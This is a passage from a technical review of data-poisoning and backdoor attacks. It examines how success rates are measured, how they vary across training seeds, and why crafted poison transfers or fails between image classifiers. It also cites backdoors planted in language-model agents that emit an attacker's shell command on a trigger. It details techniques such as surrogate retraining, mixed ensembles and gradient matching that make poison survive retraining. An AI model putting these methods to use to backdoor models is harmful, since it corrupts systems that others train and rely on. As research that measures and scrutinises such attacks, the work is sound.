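For the clean-label backdoor, normalisation and augmentation alone explain the whole fall in attack success. Halving the permitted pixel change would also have removed most of the attack's effect. The architecture hardly mattered, and the benchmark's larger patch should have helped the attacker. Augmentation probably weakens the attack because a random crop can cut out a small corner patch and a flip moves it to the opposite corner, so the network sees the trigger less often in the position used at test time.

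The hidden-trigger backdoor was more fragile. Augmentation, a different network or a smaller patch each cut its success rate by at least half, and the rate was lowest when the attacker crafted the poison on AlexNet and the victim used ResNet-18. Limiting the poison to smaller pixel changes had the least effect, but the size of that effect is uncertain because the paper gives the original limit as 16/255 in one place and implies 8/255 in another.

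None of these tests compares last-layer training with full training for the hidden-trigger backdoor while holding everything else constant, so the benchmark doesn't isolate the effect of full retraining. It shows that the attack's success rate can fall sharply even without full retraining. In a second part of the benchmark, the victim trained only the last layer of a network on new data with 1% poison, and the attacker could craft the poison on that same network. The hidden-trigger backdoor scored 10% on the leaderboard and 2% in the paper's appendix.

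Switching the optimiser from Adam to SGD reduced the success rate of only one of the two attacks tested with both, although Schwarzschild and colleagues concluded that networks trained with SGD are significantly harder to poison. Both backdoor tests already used SGD, so only the two triggerless attacks that had used Adam could show a difference. Normalisation and augmentation had a large effect on both, cutting feature collision's success rate from 92% to 42% and convex polytope's from 88% to 37%. With SGD as well, feature collision succeeded 51% of the time, and its difference from 42% could easily be chance with 100 trials each. Convex polytope fell to 12% (the main text gives 19%).

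### What one success meant

The benchmark's success rates are not attack success rates in the usual sense. In each trial, the experimenters drew a target image and a set of images to poison, trained a network, and checked whether it put that one target image in the attacker's class. They did this 100 times. With the earlier notation, and with $\theta_j$ for the weights of the network in trial $j$, the reported figure is

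$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{j=1}^{100} J\big(f_{\theta_j}(\tau(x_j))\big)$$

where $\tau$ adds the patch for a backdoor and leaves the image alone for a triggerless attack. The usual attack success rate keeps one trained network and averages over many test images.

If a backdoor scores 50% in this benchmark, every network might misclassify half of all patched images, or half of the networks might misclassify all of them. The difference matters to an attacker who gets only one attempt at poisoning a victim. Testing each trained network on many patched images would have distinguished the two cases with almost no extra compute, since training uses nearly all of it.

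The benchmark also makes it hard to tell a very weak backdoor from none. The clean-label backdoor's 1.00% is 3 successes in 300 trials. A clean ResNet-18 misclassifies about 5% of CIFAR-10 test images, and if those mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will assign about 0.6% of images to any given wrong class, or roughly 2 in 300. So the benchmark provides no evidence that the poison had any effect under these conditions.

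### Why explicit poison usually survives

Explicit poison has worked better under full training because every epoch repeats the pairing of trigger and target label. Starting from fresh weights doesn't remove that pairing from the data, no clean example contradicts it, and it is simple to learn. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer retrained small classical models, two of them linear classifiers, on images of digits and clothing, with a white square in the corner as the trigger. Attack success rates ranged from 96.67% to 100%.

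Wu and colleagues looked at the gradients to explain why networks usually learn such poison quickly. Poisoned images all push the weights towards the same label, so their gradients point in more similar directions than those of clean images, which have many different labels. The poisoned images' gradients are also larger, especially in the first epochs, perhaps because the images look so different but share a label. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, however, their combined gradient is too small to dominate the updates.

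Tajalli and colleagues provide recent results from full training. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch with SGD for 200 epochs, much as in the 2021 benchmark. With 5% of the training images poisoned, BadNets and Blend, which lays a faint picture over the whole image, both had success rates of at least 98.9% on four datasets. The differences are larger at 0.3%, which on CIFAR-10 means 150 images:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Imagenette |
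|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch, changed label) | 100% | 99.8% | 94.04% | 86.7% |
| Blend (overlay, changed label) | 94.8% | 88.6% | 84.22% | 73.5% |
| Adap-Patch (patch, weakened link to the label) | 92.2% | 2.98% | 0.26% | 0.565% |
| Narcissus (crafted, correct label) | 98.9% | 33.1% | 98.97% | 13.6% |

Clean accuracy with BadNets and Blend stayed within a percentage point of the unpoisoned models' (94.7% on CIFAR-10), so the victims were normal classifiers.

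Adap-Patch shows the limits of the explanation. The attack weakens the association between trigger and label by design, to make the poison harder to detect, and the network no longer learns that association reliably. Adding more poison didn't always help. On CIFAR-10, the success rate was only 30.1% with 5% of the training data poisoned.

Narcissus is evidence that crafted poison can survive full training. Its 98.9% success rate on CIFAR-10 isn't directly comparable with the 1.00% in the 2021 benchmark, because Narcissus allows training images to change by twice as much and uses a still stronger trigger at test time. Its success rate ranged from 13.6% to 98.97% across datasets with the same architecture and share of poison, which is a reason not to assume that a crafted attack's result on one dataset will hold on another.

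Attack success can depend on the victim's architecture even when the victim is trained in full. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, BadNets had a success rate of 100% on ResNet-18, VGG16 and ViT-Small, a small vision transformer. WaNet, which warps the image slightly, had a success rate of 98.5% on ResNet-18 but 22.12% on ViT-Small. BppAttack, which reduces the number of colours, had 99.8% on ResNet-18 and 3.47% on ViT-Small. These low rates may be partly because ViT-Small learned the task less well, since its clean accuracy was only 80.62% when trained without poison.

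High success rates remain common in papers that propose new attacks. *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), whose trigger varies from image to image, reports success rates above 97% on four image datasets, and 100% on CIFAR-10 at a 1% poisoning rate. Clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 test was 90.58%, about four points below that of Tajalli and colleagues' models, so the victim models differ in architecture or training and their results shouldn't be ranked together.

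### When the victim's training weakens the poison

The victim's ordinary training choices can weaken even explicit poison. Truong and colleagues tested four kinds of regularisation, which are extra terms or rules in training that discourage a network from fitting its data in undesirable ways. They trained 50 ResNet-50 networks with each kind and 50 with none. The training data were photographs of flowers, some of which had a black square and a false label. The attack's average success rate was 82% without regularisation and 51% with soft-nearest-neighbour loss, which acts on how the network groups images of different classes in its last hidden layer. Two other methods had smaller effects, and manifold mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images, didn't lower the average.

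Clean accuracy dropped only slightly, so an evaluator who left out the victim's regularisation might not notice the omission from accuracy alone. The victims started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and stopped training early, so the size of the effect could be different in a network trained from scratch to the end of its schedule.

Some victims augment their training set with an image generator. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) tested how this affects backdoors whose poisoned images keep their correct labels. Most existing attacks became weaker on average, and one, COMBAT, lost 14.84%. An attack designed to account for the generator did much better, usually succeeding more than 70% of the time even when the victim's network differed from the attacker's. If the victim generates extra images, the evaluator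 has to run the same generator on the poisoned data before training, because poison that the generator fails to reproduce makes up a smaller share of the enlarged dataset.

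## Repeating the measurement: seeds, targets and error bars

Training on the same poisoned data can produce very different models when only the training seed changes. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) crafted 500 dog photographs to make a network label one particular bird "dog", without using a trigger. They then trained 300 networks from random weights on CIFAR-10 with those photographs mixed in. About half of the networks labeled the bird a dog, so a single training run would have been about as likely to show a failure as a success.

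Chance enters an attack success rate in four places:

- Test inputs. The evaluator tries a finite sample of triggered prompts or images, and a language model's outputs are themselves random.
- Training seed. A new one changes the whole training run, including any random augmentation.
- Poison set. The attacker could have altered other examples, or crafted the same ones from a different random start.
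- Target. Some images, classes and behaviours are easier to attack than others.

Huang and colleagues varied several of these separately. They crafted the 500 poisoned dog photographs six times with different random seeds and trained 300 victim models on each version, and the results were almost identical. All six versions altered the same 500 photographs, though, so the test didn't measure the effect of choosing different ones. In Muhamed and colleagues' text experiments, success rates for different poison sets of equal size ranged from 3% to 80%. Huang and colleagues also found that success rates varied widely across 20 target images of aeroplanes, so much that they thought the choice of image mattered more than the pair of classes.

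The seed matters most when an attack is borderline. In another of their tests, with 72 networks at each poison level, almost every network misclassified the target when 5% of the data was poisoned, and none did without poison. At 0.5%, whether a network misclassified the target depended on the seed.

Call a target together with its poison set a case. If an evaluator tests $J$ cases, trains $m$ victims on each and tries $n$ inputs on each victim, the variance of the average ASR is roughly

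$$\mathrm{Var} \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{case}}}{J} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{Jm} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{test}}}{Jmn}$$

where the three $\sigma^2$ terms are the variances between cases, between training seeds and between test inputs. More test inputs raise $n$, which shrinks only the last term. (If all victims share one test set, as they usually do, part of that term doesn't shrink with more victims either.)

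Which terms belong in the sum depends on the question. An evaluator who wants to know what one particular poison set will do to the next victim can drop the case term, because the case is fixed. Showing that an attack method works in general requires testing many cases.

### Three seeds of one backdoor

Hu and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model with three seeds. After supervised fine-tuning, with the rare string inserted at a random position in 1,000 shell tasks, the average Pass@32 was 16.2%, followed in their table by the range 3.9 to 26.0. That range is the lowest and highest seed. (Pass@1 on the same tasks was 3.3%, with a range of 0.2% to 5.7%.) The middle seed must have scored about 18.7% to give that average, which is enough to calculate the standard deviation between seeds:

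$$s = \sqrt{\frac{(3.9-16.2)^2 + (18.7-16.2)^2 + (26.0-16.2)^2}{2}} \approx 11.3 \text{ points}$$

The standard error is $11.3/\sqrt{3} \approx 6.5$ points. This is the typical distance between an average over three seeds and the average that unlimited seeds would give. With only three runs, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.30 instead of the usual 1.96, so the interval is 16.2 plus or minus 28 points, and the margin is larger than the mean.

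A standard error that accounts only for the sampling of prompts would be far too small. With 1,000 prompts, the usual formula for a proportion gives $\sqrt{0.162 \times 0.838 / 1000}$, or 1.2 points. Pooling the three models' results as 3,000 independent trials would lower it to 0.7 points, about a tenth of the right figure.

| What the error bar shows | Range around 16.2% |
|---|---|
| Standard error from 1,000 prompts | 15.0% to 17.4% |
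| Standard error from three seeds | 9.7% to 22.7% |
| Standard deviation between seeds | 4.9% to 27.5% |
| Lowest and highest seed | 3.9% to 26.0% |
| 95% interval from three seeds | 0% to 44% |

More prompts would barely reduce the standard error across seeds. It would fall from 6.50 to about 6.47 points with infinitely many prompts, and rise to about 6.8 with only 100.

The 95% interval is rough because it assumes that the rates follow a bell curve, and a rate can't go below zero. The range from the lowest to the highest rate across seeds makes no such assumption, but with three seeds it misses the true median one time in four, when all three rates fall on the same side of it.

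Even the weakest seed produced the attacker's command on about 39 of 1,000 prompts, and the clean model never produced it, so the backdoor exists. But three seeds don't establish how strong it will be in the next model. Hu and colleagues trained only one clean model of each size, which is enough when the clean rate is zero. If a clean model often shows the target behaviour, the clean runs need several seeds too. The standard error of the difference between the poisoned and clean means is then $\sqrt{s_1^2/R_1 + s_0^2/R_0}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across runs and $R$ is the number of runs for the poisoned (1) and clean (0) models.

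### What N has to count

The formula in general is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

where $p$ is the success rate and $N$ the number of independent trials. For a statement about one finished model, $N$ is the number of test inputs. For a statement about an attack, it is the number of times that somebody carried out the whole attack afresh.

The formula suits Schwarzschild and colleagues' benchmark because each of its 100 trials had its own target, poison and network. A success rate of 45% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Their averages over three architectures contain 300 results but reuse the same 100 scenarios, so the effective $N$ is between 100 and 300. The formula is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%. For an attack with no successes in 100 trials, it gives a standard error of zero, although the true rate could be as high as 3%.

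Two other studies trained several victim networks per target. Huang and colleagues took the first ten test images of the target class, crafted poison for each and trained six networks per target, 60 in all. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) drew ten cases at random, each with its own pair of classes, target image and images to poison. They trained eight new networks per case on CIFAR-10 but only one on ImageNet, where training takes far longer.

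Eight networks trained on the same poison for the same target are not eight independent trials of the attack. If the target happens to be easy, all eight will probably succeed. The remedy is to analyse them as a cluster:

1. Average the results within each case.
2. Calculate the standard deviation of those case averages.
3. Divide it by the square root of the number of cases.

Geiping and colleagues did this, and for a small convolutional network they reported a success rate of 86.25% with a standard error of 9.43 points. Treating the 80 networks as independent would have given a standard error of 3.9 points. The ratio of the two errors implies that the 80 trainings carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. For ResNet-18, the success rate was 90.00% with a standard error of 3.87 points, against 3.4 for 80 independent trials, so clustering hardly mattered. An evaluator can't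 know in advance whether clustering will matter, but the clustered calculation is right either way.

In one comparison of defences against augmentation, the attack succeeded in all 80 networks when the victim used no augmentation. The paper reports this as 100.00% with an error of 0.00. Ten cases are too few to justify that much certainty. If a quarter of all possible cases were immune, ten chosen at random would all be vulnerable about 6% of the time.

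The difference between two attacks also has a standard error. On the small network, an older attack's objective scored 78.75% with a standard error of 7.66 points. If the two sets of trials were independent, its 7.5-point difference from gradient matching would have a standard error of about 12 points. But Geiping and colleagues ran both methods with the same random seeds, and so on the same ten cases. The standard error should therefore be calculated from the differences within each case, which they don't publish. On ResNet-18 the gap, 90% against 3.75%, is large enough to be clear without this calculation.

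A smaller gap in *MetaPoison* is less convincing. Poison succeeded in 60% of victim runs when the attacker regularly restarted the surrogate networks from new random weights, and in 51% when every restart used the same weights. Huang and colleagues call the improvement modest but significant. Even if each figure comes from 100 independent runs, the difference has a standard error of 7 points, so the 9-point gap could easily be due to chance.

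### When the seed hardly matters, and when it swamps the result

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, attacked simple classifiers and neural networks, again without a trigger. They repeated each attack on linear support vector machines and logistic regression four times, and in most settings all four runs produced the same number of errors. These models have a convex loss, meaning it has a single lowest level, so training ends in practically the same place from any start.

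Their small neural network told handwritten 1s from 7s, and the attacker wanted it to read 1s as 7s. With the same amount of poison, changing only the order of the batches or only the initial weights gave wildly different error rates. To compare their attack with a simpler one, they removed both sources of chance by training the network on the whole dataset at every step and letting the attacker know the victim's initial weights. Their attack then did clearly better. Against ten victims with unknown initial weights, it still did better than the simpler attack, but it was weaker and its results varied a great deal.

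Removing chance in this way is reasonable for comparing two attacks, but it can't measure the attack success rate against a real victim, whose seed the attacker doesn't know.

Some studies still use a single seed. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (Khan and Abusaqer, 2026) used one throughout and gave no error bars. Two of its three models were convex, so a new training seed would probably change little for them. But the random draw also determined which 8,000 images were used for training, which 2,000 for testing and which were poisoned, and a single draw can't show how much those choices mattered. Success rates were at least 96.67% in all 18 conditions, so the main finding probably holds, but the small differences between conditions are unreliable.

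### The same average from different risks

An average can also hide what kind of risk a poison set poses. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025), a study of how much training examples influence the finished model, describes two harmful examples. Removing one raises accuracy by 0.1 points every time, and removing the other raises it by 1 point in one training run out of ten, so the average effect is the same. Someone who trains once should care more about the first, and someone who trains many times and keeps the best model should care more about the second.

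An average ASR of 10% could come from a backdoor that works perfectly in one training run out of ten and never in the others. An evaluator who trained three victim models would miss it 73% of the time. Real results can be nearly this uneven. With the file-path trigger, Hu and colleagues' largest model had an average Pass@32 of 30.2% right after pretraining, but its three seeds scored about 1%, 4% and 85%.

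Panda and colleagues therefore define the influence of a set of examples over a distribution of training runs. Influence is how easily a statistical test could tell many models trained with the examples from many trained without them, using the same measurement on each model. Computing this directly would take hundreds of training runs, so their method estimates it from gradients collected during a single run.

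The test used Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on data that included 50 instructions slanted against Joe Biden. Across three training runs, the method placed an average of more than 60% of the slanted examples in the fifth of the data it ranked most influential, compared with 44% for LESS, an older gradient method. The method's scores also varied 64% less between seeds, relative to their size. This makes it a steadier tool for finding suspicious data, but it doesn't replace repeated training runs of the victim model.

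Older influence scores can be very unstable. When the same authors swapped the order of two training images for a small digit classifier, one image's high score fell sharply.

### Worst cases and lucky winners

The mean ASR is the right measure of the expected damage to a victim who trains once. A defender may care more about the chance of ending up with a badly compromised model, which depends on the upper tail of the distribution. Three runs give very little information about that tail. If runs are independent, a fourth has a one-in-four chance of having a higher ASR than the first three. An evaluator needs 29 runs to be 95% sure of seeing at least one from the worst tenth of the distribution. Evaluators should publish the ASR of every run so that readers can judge the spread.

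Reporting the highest run overstates the attack's strength. Suppose an attacker tries 100 poison sets, trains one victim on each and keeps the set with the highest score. Suppose all 100 are equally good, with a true average of 16% and the 11-point standard deviation between seeds from the example above. If the rates follow a bell curve, the winning set will score about 44% by luck alone, and new victims trained on it will average 16%. If some sets really are better, the winner will probably be one of them, but its score will still overstate its true average.

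The fix is to freeze the chosen poison set, train new victims on it with new seeds, and report only those results. Geiping and colleagues used one group of random seeds to tune their CIFAR-10 attack and another to evaluate it, and they advise later researchers to draw entirely new cases. Their attack also makes eight attempts at each poison set and keeps the one whose gradients match best on the attacker's own network. Because this choice doesn't use any victim runs, it doesn't inflate the success rate measured afterwards.

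A lucky seed can also distort a trend. Hu and colleagues compared single runs to find out how the backdoor weakens with less poison, and the run at the full 0.1% budget was the strongest of their three seeds. The finished agent scored 20.0% in that run and 0.8% with a tenth of the poison, a 25-fold drop. The drop is 13-fold from the three-seed average of 10.5%, and less than fivefold from the weakest seed. Less poison clearly weakened the backdoor, but we can't tell from these runs by how much.

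### How many runs to buy

For one fixed poison set, the number of victim runs $R$ needed for a margin of $h$ points either way is

$$R \approx \left(\frac{t\,s}{h}\right)^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation between runs and $t$ the multiplier for a 95% interval, which is 4.30 for three runs and close to 2 for more than twenty. With the 11.3 points from the rare-string example, and Hu and colleagues' training times for pretraining and fine-tuning the largest model, the bill looks like this:

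| Victim runs | 95% margin | Approximate processor-days (H200) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±28 points | 220 |
| 4 | ±18 points | 300 |
| 8 | ±9 points | 600 |
| 22 | ±5 points | 1,640 |
| 125 | ±2 points | 9,300 |

Of the additional runs in the table, the fourth reduces the margin most for the compute it adds. Four runs take a third more compute than three and cut the margin by over a third, mostly because the multiplier falls quickly at first.

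A standard deviation estimated from three runs is very uncertain, and the true one here could be as low as 6 points or several times higher than 11. It is better to train four or five victims first, recalculate $s$, and then decide how many more are worth training. If each trained network yields only a single success or failure, as in attacks on one target image, many more runs are needed. At a success rate near 50%, a margin of error of 10 points requires about 96 independent runs, and 5 points requires about 384.

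When the question is about an attack method, the evaluator also has to divide the budget between new cases and repeated victims. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between victims of the same case, which is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they are no more alike than victims of different cases. The most efficient number of victims per case is

$$m = \sqrt{\frac{\text{cost of crafting one poison set}}{\text{cost of training one victim}} \times \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

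Results for the small network in *Witches' Brew* imply a $\rho$ of about 0.7. Even if crafting a poison set took ten times as much compute as training a victim, two victims per case would be enough, and the remaining compute should go to new targets. For ResNet-18, where $\rho$ was about 0.05, the same compute ratio would justify about 14 victims per case.

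## Why poison crafted on one model can fail on another

An attacker has to finish crafting the poison before the victim trains their model. The attacker can train surrogate networks, but the victim's model will start from different random weights, train on the images in a different order and perhaps use a different architecture.

### A training run inside an optimisation problem

Write $\delta_i$ for the change the attacker makes to training image $i$. The attacker's problem, as Souri and colleagues set it out, is then

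$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathcal{L}\big(f_{\theta(\delta)}(\tau(x)),\,y_{\text{tgt}}\big)\Big]\quad\text{where}\quad \theta(\delta)\in\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The right-hand part is the victim's training, which finds weights $\theta(\delta)$ with a low loss on the altered dataset. The left-hand part is the attacker's aim, which is for a model with those weights to give patched source-class images the target label. In the main CIFAR-10 experiment of *Sleeper Agent*, $\delta_i$ is zero for all but 500 images.

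Researchers have solved problems of this kind directly for support vector machines and logistic regression, but that isn't practical for a deep network. The 500 images contain about 1.5 million adjustable values, and each value affects the final weights through every later step of training, so an exact calculation would have to differentiate through the entire run. A deep network can also reach a low training loss with many different sets of weights. The seed determines which set the victim ends up with, so even an exact solution would apply only to the run it was computed for.

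Differentiating through even a couple of training steps takes a lot of compute. MetaPoison, the attack by Huang and colleagues, does this on 24 surrogate networks at different stages of training. Geiping and colleagues estimated that this takes as much compute as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training per poison set, and that poisoning ImageNet this way would take over 500 GPU-days. Their own attack, Witches' Brew, took less than four GPU-hours because it uses one fixed set of weights.

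### Matching gradients

Let $g$ be the gradient that the victim follows in one training step, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ the attacker's loss, which is low when the attack works. After a small step with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta-\eta g)\approx \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)-\eta\, g^{\top}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(\theta)$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, their inner product is positive, and a victim who is only trying to fit the training data also lowers the attacker's loss. Ideally the poison would produce the attacker's gradient at every $\theta$ the victim passes through. Geiping and colleagues consider that infeasible, partly because gradient sizes change so much during training. They match only the direction, by minimising the cosine measure $\mathcal{A}$ given earlier for *Sleeper Agent*, and only at the weights $\theta_s$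 of a trained surrogate.

The paper also proves that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the steps are small enough, the victim will reach a point where the attacker's loss has levelled off. It says the proof's strongest assumption is that the gradients stay aligned, because the attacker optimises alignment at $\theta_s$ but the victim trains at other weights.

Gradient alignment carries over to some extent. Geiping and colleagues tracked it while training a ResNet-18 and found that the training gradient on poisoned data stayed positively aligned with the attacker's gradient throughout. On clean data the alignment turned negative, so ordinary training worked against the attacker.

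Poison transfers better if the attacker imitates the victim's training. When the victim trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, poison crafted without augmentation succeeded 32.5% of the time. Success rose to 91.25% when the attacker also used random crops and flips while crafting. Each figure comes from only ten cases, with standard errors of 12 and 6 points respectively, but the difference is too large for that error to explain.

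### Estimating how the weights will shift

The other common shortcut starts from a finished model with weights $\hat\theta$, where the average training gradient is zero. Changing one of the $n$ training examples, $z$, by a small amount $\delta$ makes that gradient slightly different from zero. The weights then have to move until it is zero again, and the influence-function estimate of this movement is

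$$\Delta\hat\theta\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\big[\nabla_z\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(z,\hat\theta)\big]\,\delta$$

The bracket gives the change in the example's gradient per unit change in the example. The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix describing how the average gradient changes as the weights change. Multiplying $\Delta\hat\theta$ by the gradient of any measurement, such as the log-probability of the target class, gives the predicted change in that measurement. The attacker can then choose the $\delta$ with the largest predicted effect. Rosser and colleagues craft their poison this way, but they approximate $H$ because the full matrix has a row and a column for every weight.

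Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues examined five doubtful assumptions behind such estimates in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023). They found ways around four, including the assumption that the loss is convex. The remaining one is that a small change in the training loss leads to a proportionally small change in the final weights. If $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change in the loss, $\eta_s$ the learning rate at step $s$, and $A$ and $C$ constants that depend on the loss, their bound on the distance between the two runs is

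$$\|\theta_{\varepsilon,T}-\theta_{0,T}\|\le C\varepsilon\sum_{s<T}\eta_s\Big(1+e^{2A\sum_{s<T}\eta_s}\Big)$$

An upper bound can be far too pessimistic, but in their experiments with BERT and a ResNet the distance really did grow exponentially.

Schioppa and colleagues also tested the predictions directly by slightly reducing the weight of one training example, resuming training from a checkpoint, and comparing the actual changes in test loss with the predicted ones. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then dropped quickly and hovered around zero. For the ResNet, it was lower from the start and declined steadily. The runs they compared started from the same checkpoint and used the same batches in the same order, which favours the estimate far more than a newly trained victim model would. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited number of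 further training steps, and that it's a mistake to judge them by how well they predict the results of retraining from scratch.

Rubinstein and Hopkins report in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that, even in logistic regression, influence estimates tend to understate the effect of removing training examples when a model has many parameters relative to its data. For large language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* cites several studies in which estimated influence corresponded only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting examples.

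Gradient matching and the influence estimate both assume small changes and known weights. Retraining from scratch keeps the pixel changes small but replaces the weights. Gradient matching can still work if the gradients also stay aligned during the victim's training. The influence estimate describes a small shift around $\hat\theta$, and a victim that starts from new random weights may never come near $\hat\theta$. When Rosser and colleagues tested their poison across two small image architectures, it transferred weakly and unevenly, even though their method retrains only from a late checkpoint.

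### Sleeper Agent on new victims

*Sleeper Agent* is the most thorough test of whether a crafted backdoor can survive retraining from scratch. Souri and colleagues train a surrogate on clean data and use it to pick the target-class images with the largest training gradients, since these can change the weights most. They then adjust the pixels of these images to improve gradient alignment. They periodically retrain the surrogate on the current poisoned dataset, then continue adjusting the images using its new weights. Finally, they train victim models from new random weights on the final poisoned dataset.

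When the attack altered 1% of CIFAR-10 and used a surrogate with the same architecture as the victim, its success rate was 85.27% on ResNet-18, 72.92% on MobileNet-V2 and 75.15% on VGG11. The standard errors were 5 to 6 percentage points.

The retraining matters because a surrogate trained on clean data is the wrong model of the victim, who will train on the poison. Perturbations can overfit to the clean surrogate's weights. On ResNet-18, Souri and colleagues removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed:

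| Version of the attack | ASR on new victims |
|---|---|
| Patch always in the same corner | 19.25% |
| Patch in random positions | 33.95% |
| Random positions, surrogate retrained | 59.42% |
| Random positions, images chosen by gradient size | 63.49% |
| All three | 85.27% |

Retraining raised the attack success rate by about 25 points without image selection and 22 points with it. Most of the benefit came by the fourth retraining. Success was 63.49% with no retraining, 70.66% with two retrainings, 85.27% with four and 86.48% with eight. Each figure has an error of about 6 points, so two retrainings can't be distinguished from none, but four clearly helped. On ImageNet, with 0.05% of images altered, two retrainings raised the rate from 22% to 44%.

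An alternative is to craft the poison on several surrogates at once, so that it can't overfit to any one set of weights. Using four copies of ResNet-18, trained from different seeds and not retrained, raised attack success from 63.49% to 74.81%. With retraining, four copies reached 88.45%, only 3 points more than a single retrained surrogate. Retraining and using several surrogates therefore seem to address much the same problem.

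Attack success varied widely between trials. Souri and colleagues note that it exceeded 95% in most trials, so the others must have been much lower to give a mean of 85%. In 24 further runs, each with a new random patch and pair of classes, the mean was 82.05% with a standard error of 5.80 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs. They attribute much of the variation to the choice of classes, since an object that fills the image can dominate the patch.

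### Victims with an unfamiliar architecture

Poison is harder to transfer to a new architecture than to a new seed because the surrogate and victim no longer have corresponding weights. The attack then depends on similar images producing useful gradients in both models.

| Surrogates used to craft the poison | Retrained while crafting | ResNet-18 victim | MobileNet-V2 victim | VGG11 victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
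| One network of the victim's architecture | 4 times | 85.27% | 72.92% | 75.15% |
| One ResNet-18 | 4 times | – | 29.10% | 31.96% |
| Two MobileNet-V2s and two ResNet-34s | No | 70.30% | – | 46.48% |
| Four networks, victim's architecture excluded | No | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six networks, victim's architecture included | No | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

With a single surrogate, crafting the poison on ResNet-18 instead of the victim's own architecture lowered the attack success rate by about 44 percentage points on MobileNet-V2 and 43 on VGG11. Using the success rate on ResNet-18 victims to predict the rate on either of these networks would have overstated it by more than 50 points.

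Mixed ensembles did much better. Those that excluded the victim's architecture averaged 53.6% success. This isn't directly comparable with the 85% in the top row, because those surrogates were retrained during crafting and the ensembles were not. A fairer comparison uses only unretrained ensembles. Against a ResNet-18 victim, four copies of ResNet-18 gave 74.81% and four networks of other architectures gave 63.11%, about 12 points less. Souri and colleagues don't report a mixed ensemble with retraining, so 53.6% may be well below what this attack could achieve.

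The 70.30% in the table is weaker evidence of transfer than it looks, because ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18. Transfer can also depend on which model is the surrogate, so an evaluator who tests only one direction can't assume the same result in the other. A VGG11 surrogate produced a 57.47% success rate on ResNet-18, while a ResNet-18 surrogate produced 31.96% on VGG11.

Crafting poison on more models of the same architecture doesn't necessarily help it transfer to a different one. In Geiping and colleagues' triggerless attack, poison crafted on one ResNet-18 succeeded against 8% of VGG11 victims, and poison crafted on four ResNet-18s succeeded against 7%. An ensemble that included two VGG11s raised this to 35%. Researchers reporting an ensemble result should therefore list the architectures in the ensemble and say whether the victim's was among them.

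These experiments vary the architecture but keep most of the training recipe fixed. Surrogates and victims all use SGD with the same momentum, weight decay, batch size and basic augmentation. Changing how the victim trains can also weaken the poison. On ResNet-18, the attack success rate was 69.75%, with a standard error of nearly 11 points, when the victim trained on blends of pairs of images. It was 52.83% under adversarial training, in which the victim trains on images altered to fool the network.

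Geiping and colleagues tested their poison on a system whose design they couldn't see. They used ResNet-18 to craft a poisoned version of ImageNet and uploaded it to Google's Cloud AutoML, which trains a model for the customer. The attacker's label was among the model's top five predictions in all five runs and was the top prediction in one. The poison therefore had an effect on an unknown system, but this was a single case and used pixel changes of up to 32 steps, so it doesn't give a useful estimate of the success rate.

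### Reconciling the high and low scores

Earlier tests had found much less transfer. Schwarzschild and colleagues moved the poison from three older attacks to victims with a different architecture, and every success rate was below 20%. The drop was especially large for Bullseye Polytope in their transfer-learning test, where the victim trains only the last layer. The attack succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's frozen network, but 8.5% of the time on frozen networks the attacker hadn't seen.

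Most of these attacks match features, altering the poisoned images until a surrogate model's internal representation of them is close to its representation of the image the attacker wants misclassified. If the victim uses the same frozen representation, its last layer will tend to treat the two alike. A network trained from scratch learns its own representation, which may separate them easily. Gradient matching instead takes all the layers into account and is meant to influence how the weights develop during training.

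Souri and colleagues compared their attack, *Sleeper Agent*, with the two backdoors from the 2021 benchmark, using the same class pairs, the same 1% budget and the same 16/255 limit on pixel changes, and tested each attack on 1,000 patched images. *Sleeper Agent* averaged 80.47% success across ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and VGG11, while the hidden-trigger backdoor averaged 4.09% and the clean-label backdoor 3.66%. The low scores in the earlier benchmark were therefore largely due to the attacks it tested rather than a general limit on crafted poison.

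The 80.47% was measured under looser limits than the benchmark's original ones. With pixel changes limited to the benchmark's 8/255, but a larger patch than the benchmark allowed, *Sleeper Agent* succeeded 37.32% of the time on ResNet-18. The description of the three-way comparison also doesn't specify which surrogates produced the poison, so the comparison is not evidence about unseen architectures.

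Recent work has examined retraining from new initialisations in more detail than transfer to newer architectures. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 900 triggerless gradient-matching attacks on images of aeroplanes, training eight newly initialised ResNet-18 victims for each attack. The average success rate was 78.94%. All eight victims misclassified the target in 58.67% of the attacks, and at most three did in 17.44%.

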